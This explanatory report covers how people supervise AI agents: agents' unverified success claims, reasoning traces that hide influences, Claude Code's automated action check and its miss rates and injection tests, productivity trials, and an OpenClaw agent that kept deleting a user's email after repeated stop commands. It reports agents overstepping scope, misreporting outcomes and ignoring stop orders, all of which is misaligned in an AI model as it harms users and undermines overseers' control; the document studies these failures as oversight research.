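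Users can't easily tell from a report's level of detail that something went wrong. Reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code than in other sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about an outcome, such as passing tests, if the log contains no action that verified it. But automating that check may be difficult. In a sample of 99 claims, an AI model classified 66 as supported by the log, while a human coder found support for only 36, so the model clearly accepted too many. The sample doesn't show how often agents make unsupported claims, because the researchers deliberately chose a mixture of claims.

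An agent's stated reasons are harder to check than its actions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer in a model's instructions. Models frequently used the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The review also cites evidence that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used measurements from inside nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The models often kept writing out their reasoning afterward. They were much smaller than today's leading models, but larger models may be no easier to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

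Displayed reasoning can still be useful. If an agent writes that it is estimating a child's ticket price, the user learns about a problem, whatever else influenced the answer. But when the agent mentions no problem, that is poor evidence that there isn't one. An interface should therefore rely on the log and the original pages where it can, and show the agent's reasoning mainly to help users decide where to look. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* found reasoning helpful for oversight only when they could keep up with it and make sense of it.

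### Checks that could reveal the error

A user can spend time checking and still not test the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functionality.

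Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.

One function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30, and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more in other ways.

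Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed a defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they didn't. They also improved with feedback or practice, fixing 28% of the hidden defects before they saw how their first three solutions had done and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be less steep in general.

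Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should explain what a passed test establishes, point out requirements that nobody has tested, and help users build a test that could fail. They didn't try these ideas, and people may leave writing good tests to the same agent that made the mistake. For the aquarium passes, though, the interface would only have to ask the user to look up the price of one child's ticket, which should take less time than reading the rest of the trace.

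## Claude Code: replacing permission prompts with an automated check

Traces help users find mistakes that an agent has already made. A permission prompt can prevent a mistake, but only if the user reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked for approval at almost every step. During 2026 Anthropic replaced most of those prompts with an automated check of the agent's actions, because its data suggested that many users were approving the prompts by reflex.

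### Approving every command

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the tool used to ask for permission before every file change and every command. To get a failing test fixed, a developer might have to approve running the test, editing a file, running the test again, editing a second file, and so on. Developers therefore couldn't leave a large task running unattended.

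In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. But the 39% does show that Claude Code's users are willing to say no when they have an opinion about the question.

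Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. Without an automated check, many of these people would realistically have had no check.

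### From preview to default

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, which hands most approvals to a second AI model, as a research preview limited to its Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team.

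People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Anyone can use a keystroke to go back to approving actions by hand, and an organisation can turn auto mode off.

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved each action carefully. By August, the company was saying that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it had tested. Both claims can be true, because the second compares auto mode with how people typically use the prompts rather than with careful approval.

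### What the check sees

In auto mode, Claude Code handles a proposed action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let almost any command run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Developers normally keep earlier versions of these files, so they can review and reverse the edits.
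3. It sends nearly everything else to the check, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network.

The check is a separate language model. It reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or proposed, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, the contents of web pages and files, or the output of commands.

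Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to approve a bad action. People in the trace studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is one reason to use a reviewer that never sees the agent's account. Leaving out web pages and command output protects the check from instructions an attacker has hidden in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs also made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

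A drawback is that the check can lack facts the agent has. If the agent looks up a list of running jobs and proposes to cancel one, the check may have no information about whose job it is.

The check works in two passes. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March, when the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

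| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in employees' ordinary work. The second pass would cut the false alarms in such a sample from about 850 to 40, which makes the system bearable to use, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first pass caught. The second column comes from 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for the two passes combined could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader consent than it was.

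### What it blocks

By November 2026, the default rules had dozens of entries. They cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing a live product, sending confidential data to outsiders, discarding unsaved work and disabling tests that protect security. Claude Code can normally install software that the project already lists and read public web pages.

Many of the rules depend on both the action and what the user asked for. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The check is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

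Auto mode has also stopped the agent from making a problem worse while trying to solve it. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

Users can tighten or loosen the limits in ordinary language. If a developer writes "don't push", the check should block attempts to send code to the shared server, even though the default rules often allow them. Permission has to be more specific than a prohibition. To approve overwriting a shared branch's history, the user has to name both the action and the branch, and the approval normally covers only that action.

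Limits stated in the conversation aren't completely dependable, because the check rereads them from there each time, and Claude Code can remove the message that set a limit when it condenses a long conversation to save space. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a permanent rule in the settings.

### What happens after a block

Magentic-UI's action guard prompts the user about a risky step, whereas Claude Code's check blocks the step and sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recently blocked actions. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore usually try again without the user having to do anything.

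If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If nobody is available to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of the work.

The thresholds look sensible if the false alarm rate is as low as Anthropic's 0.4%. At that rate, 20 false alarms would take 5,000 actions on average. If false alarms were random, the chance that any given three actions in a row would all trigger one is about one in 16 million, so three straight blocks almost certainly have a common cause. Either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or the check lacks information, such as the fact that a server belongs to the user's company. Anthropic says missing information is the usual explanation. The user can probably settle either problem in seconds, so this is a good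 time to interrupt.

However, this safeguard fails when the check approves a harmful action, because the user isn't alerted. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request calls for them. This reduces interruptions, but in the experiments with incomplete requests, agents did much better when they could ask about what was missing.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

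Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic put the same commands through the automated check. None of the dangerous commands ran.

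The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%. The check stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

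If a company had required both the check and the person to approve each command, together they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is just 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

People refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. At that rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the check missed, but they refused only six. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, and a second reviewer is much less useful if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

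Prompts also take up the person's time. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and each prompt took five seconds, a person who met 1,053 dangerous commands would have to answer about a million prompts, which would take roughly 1,460 hours. Without the automated check, answering those prompts would stop 143 dangerous commands, or about one every ten hours. With the check already running, it would stop six more, or about one every 240 hours. Preventing the loss of a company's database might be worth 240 hours, but the company would do better to use prompts only for commands that could cause such a loss.

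### How much of this is fatigue

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check stopped the same share regardless of session length.

This is what approval fatigue would predict, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If everyone had kept to the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Some testers may already have had the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work. Others may not have understood the command, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Fewer prompts would help with the habit but would do little for someone who can't tell what a command will do.

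A clearer prompt might help in that case by stating the effect ("This deletes the customer database and there is no backup") above the command. Anthropic's experiment compared the check with Claude Code's existing prompts, so it doesn't show how well people would do with better ones.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic built the check, paid for the study and sells the product. It has published only a summary of the study, without explaining how it chose the commands. The "clearly dangerous" commands are presumably the kind that the check's rules describe, which would favour the check.

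The summary also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so the 89% means little without the number of harmless commands the same check would have blocked in those sessions. The March figure of 0.4% suggests very few, but it comes from Anthropic employees and an earlier version. Gusto, a payroll company and customer, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but didn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

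The testers also had little reason to worry, because they had nothing to lose by wiping a practice environment, whereas a developer who wipes their employer's production database may lose their job. People protecting their own work would surely do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the check, and a quarter of real sessions were already running with prompts switched off. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the check does better than people typically do when they respond to prompts.

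The finding that a person adds almost nothing to the check is less robust, because it depends on six refusals. If an experienced developer working on their own system caught half of the 116 commands the check missed, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still recommends manual approval for sensitive work.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that the check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions from attackers.

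To test that risk, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code through content it read. None succeeded with auto mode on. But without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves seem to account for most of the resistance. An earlier exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check more directly with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

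### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

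These were real developers working on real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions because those run longer and contain more that looks suspicious. The bias could equally run the other way, in which case auto mode would be even safer than it appears. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to check for either bias.

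Users also chose their mode, and in March the company had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. If people followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work on systems where serious harm was possible.

### Preventing damage and following the user's wishes

An action can be safe by most standards and still not be what the user wanted. Two research teams outside Anthropic have tested auto mode on requests with unclear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the spring preview, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. They found that it let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

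*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated those tasks with a much newer version of Claude Code (2.1.311) and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. For each task, the benchmark specified which items the agent was allowed to touch.

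Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went outside those limits (46%) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within them (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. It approved the other 13 forbidden actions (54%), while the competing checks approved 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions.

Most of these errors occurred because the agent had never seen the rule it broke. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer with no knowledge of the project would also have struggled to catch them.

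The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for instance that the agent could delete only files that belonged to the user and to a particular component. They ran the same actions past each check again, with and without the sentence. For Claude Code, this was the result:

| | Original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions approved | 67% | 8% |
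| Permitted actions blocked | 42% | 2% |

The sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter check normally reduces one and increases the other. When Yang and colleagues instead used stronger models for the checks, the results didn't reliably improve, which makes sense if the checks lacked the necessary information.

The check is there partly because agents are unpredictable, but it doesn't always give the same answer either, which is why the original-request figures in the table differ from the earlier ones. When it was run three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, with the same requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

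Stating the limits in advance helped the agents even more than the checks did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code got exactly the right result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Real users won't do quite this well. They have to think of a limit before they can state it, whereas the researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answers and tested only complete, correct ones. The researchers also used tasks that the benchmark's designers had made ambiguous on purpose, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary work.

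Still, stating limits takes little time. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to write "only my files, only in the test environment". Answering four permission prompts at five seconds each takes just as long, and the user would have to spot a colleague's files in one of them. An interface could help by asking about limits when a request involves deleting or cancelling things, as Yang and colleagues suggest for unclear cases. They didn't measure how often an agent would need to ask.

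### Using the check outside software development

Anthropic's published evidence is specific to Claude Code, as the company says. In other Claude apps, the agent may edit documents, fill in forms or use websites. Software developers usually have earlier versions of their files and automatic tests to fall back on. Most people who ask an agent to deal with their email or book a hotel have neither, so a mistaken approval can be harder for them to reverse.

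Some prompts remain in those settings. According to Anthropic, Claude's browser tools ask before acting on a new website, and automated checks that can see the latest screenshot run alongside these prompts. In August, 9to5Mac reported that the agent in Claude's Chrome side panel would still ask before making purchases or sharing personal data, even with automatic approval on.

Purchases are a good place to keep a permission prompt, because whether to approve one often depends on the user's preferences as well as on safety. If the agent is about to book a non-refundable room in Leeds for the wrong night, a check for deleted data, leaked passwords or hijacked instructions would not catch the mistake. The traveller would notice the wrong date at once if the prompt showed it.

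## Coding agents in daily use: how people supervise and how much time they save

People who use Claude Code a lot tend to approve fewer of its actions by hand but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported this in February, before the company released auto mode. Stepping in only when something looks wrong should take less of a developer's time than answering every prompt. It has been harder to establish whether developers save time overall, partly because many no longer want to do the comparison tasks without AI.

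### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from agents that customers had built on Claude, where the researchers could see individual actions but not how these fitted together. Claude classified the interactions because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

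The researchers divided Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
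| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Full automatic approval means the user let the session run without approving anything by hand. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it, and step in when it goes wrong or needs redirecting.

The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in a further 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the code.

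Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex goals, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Across all goals, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These questions let people direct Claude without watching it, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

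### Other explanations for the change

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's defaults could also explain some of the change. Everyone started on manual approval, so a newcomer who would have preferred automatic approval from the first day appears in the data as someone who switched later.

Self-selection could matter just as much. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Following the same users over time would help separate temperament from the effect of experience, but the published curves pool all users who had reached each session count.

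Users who have switched off approval prompts can't object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Some interruptions therefore probably replace refusals, and the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users object to more of what the agent does.

It also doesn't show how closely they watch. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. They may have watched those turns and been happy with them, or they may not have been watching. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

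Interviews show better how people monitor agents in practice. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) spoke to developers at three companies that use auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to approving each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

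Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so the interviewees aren't a fair sample of its users. But the three men have settled on much the same policy as LookOut's formula would produce, in which the agent asks only about actions where a mistake would be most serious.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were about details such as which files to change and which commands to run.

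On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This fits Anthropic's August announcement, in which users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Developers evidently have opinions about what to build, and an interface that asks about the plan is more likely to get a considered answer. However, the percentages give every decision equal weight, and a user may care more about a single execution decision, such as choosing a command that deletes a database, than about the whole plan.

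The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python can rank as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case the script gets wrong.

Experts got more work out of each prompt, typically about 12 actions compared with about five for novices. Novices had verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered to a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

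Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

The researchers compared sessions of the same type, value, month and subject, so experts choosing easier work doesn't fully explain the gap. But the expertise rating and the judgement of success both came from the same transcript. If a session goes badly and Claude keeps having to correct the user, the user will look less expert, which could account for some of the apparent benefit of expertise.

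A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns would step in at least once in 31% of sessions, compared with 19% for a new user who interrupts 5%. But experienced users may well monitor each action less closely, even though they interrupt more turns. If their prompts set off more actions in the same proportion as experts' prompts do, they would interrupt about a quarter less often per action than new users. This comparison is rough, because experience with Claude Code isn't the same as expertise at a task.

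The accountant is the most useful case for designers. Showing them the Python would help little, because they can't read it. A list of the rules the script enforces, with a few transactions worked through, would let them use their knowledge of accounting.

### METR's 2025 trial

Estimates of how much coding tools help vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of this research, found that studies use "productivity" to mean the time a task takes, developers' own impressions, or counts of code changes. Of these, only task time comes close to measuring net time saved.

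METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial to measure time directly, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use other tools or none. They reported their own times, and most recorded their screens.

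Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken 96.

The screen recordings show where some of the time went. Developers spent 9% of it reviewing or cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for the AI. Applied to the same two-hour task, the net-time formula gives:

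| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Time by hand | 120 |
| Reviewing and cleaning up AI output | 13 |
| Waiting for the AI | 6 |
| Everything else, including prompting and coding by hand | 124 |
| **Net time saved** | **−23** |

The formula needs the "everything else" row because these developers still did much of the work themselves. Even if a better interface had removed all the reviewing and waiting, the task would still have taken 124 minutes, so at best they would have matched their time without AI. They also couldn't safely have skipped the review, because they accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. The calculation is approximate because the percentages come from 74 recorded tasks and the slowdown comes from all 246.

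The trial is now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the developers knew their projects so well that they had unusually little to gain from AI help. With only 16 developers, the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap between how much time developers thought they saved and what was measured may be more likely to persist. It matters for agency as well as efficiency, since people decide what to delegate partly by how much time they think they save.

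### What has changed since

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

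The study ran into trouble because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks by hand, at $50 an hour instead of the original $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

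Withholding a single task from a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, plus one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If they withhold the long task, the trial measures no saving, even though AI would cut the total time for all eleven tasks from 40 hours to 22, or by 45%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speedup of 6% in the trial. The estimate rises to 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large effect, which were used to test how much selection could matter.

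METR has also tried cheaper methods. One analysis (METR, 2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR divided that by the time the person spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, a way of working that the earlier trials weren't designed to capture.

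METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit, partly because people use agents for tasks they otherwise wouldn't bother with, which saves no time. In one small sample, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken by hand. People also spend part of the day on work that agents don't speed up. Someone who is four times faster for four hours of coding and no faster in four hours of meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done over the day.

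The method may also miss much of the time people spend checking the agent's work. METR counted a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message to Claude Code during it. If a developer spent half an hour reading the agent's code without sending a message, the method could leave out most of that time.

Self-reported gains have continued to rise. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Value isn't the same as speed, but people's impressions in that trial were wrong by a wide margin, so these estimates should be discounted somewhat.

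METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the most recent experiment, gave AI to every participant, which avoids the shortage of people willing to work without it. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

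This is good evidence that newer models save their users time compared with older ones, because it measures the person's minutes rather than the machine's. But it was a pilot with only one task, which suited agents well because anyone can check whether a program is faster by timing it. It also can't show how much time agents save compared with working by hand.

People still need to check the work of better models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee's work.

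### When a colleague does the checking

The net-time formula counts only the user's time. But in most companies, a colleague reviews a developer's code before it goes into the product, so an agent can save its user time while making the reviewer spend more.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this in records from 718 companies. They compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times, from January 2021 to March 2026. After companies adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (sets of changes for colleagues to review). But the number of tasks and projects they finished didn't rise significantly, and the estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks didn't appear to have grown.

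Review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose an agent saves a developer 30 minutes on a change, but a colleague takes 15 minutes longer to review it and the developer then spends 20 minutes revising it. The developer still saves 10 minutes, but the team as a whole loses 5.

This wasn't a randomised trial, and companies that adopted agents early may differ from the others in ways the method can't correct for. Some companies may also need time to reorganise code review. But the analytics company Faros AI has seen a similar pattern among 22,000 developers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), their individual gains lasted until at least May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

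The reviewer also knows less than the person who ran the agent. They didn't write the request or watch the work, so they may not know which parts the developer checked. An interface could include the original request, the agent's assumptions and the tests already run in each pull request, so the reviewer wouldn't have to work these out again. None of these studies tested such an interface.

### What the figures for auto mode count

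Anthropic reports that developers who adopted auto mode made about 25% more code contributions. They chose to adopt it, so they may already have been more enthusiastic or busier. They could also have worked longer hours, and contributions measure output, not time. Chen and Stratton found a similar rise in pull requests without a clear rise in finished work.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Each permission prompt was an interruption, so removing most of them was almost bound to have this effect. The figure is little help in estimating how much time the prompts took.

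Suppose an agent used to ask for permission once a minute and each answer took five seconds. The user spent five minutes answering prompts for every hour the agent worked. With interruptions nine times further apart, answering takes about half a minute, which saves the user roughly four and a half minutes an hour. They save more if the prompts broke their concentration, or if the agent sat idle until they came back. But one extra mistake every three hours that takes 15 minutes to repair would cancel the time saved on answering prompts.

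The larger benefit may be that people can leave the agent unattended. Kai Zhou told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., producing three pull requests. Those seven hours took none of his time, but the time he saved depends on how long the work would have taken him by hand, whether he would have done it at all, and how long he and his colleagues spent reviewing the pull requests in the morning.

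## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: stopping an agent and undoing its work

A stop control protects users only if they can reach it and the agent stops when they use it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email and kept going when she told it to stop. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she was messaging it from her phone.

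### What happened

Yue had asked the agent to look through another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked on a test inbox for weeks (Fortune, 2026), but her real inbox was much larger. Like Claude Code, OpenClaw summarises conversations that get too long, a process called compaction. Yue believes her instruction disappeared during compaction.

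Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts. If the summary kept that job and dropped the exception for the new inbox, the agent would have treated the new inbox like the others.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Her screenshot shows the agent still running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

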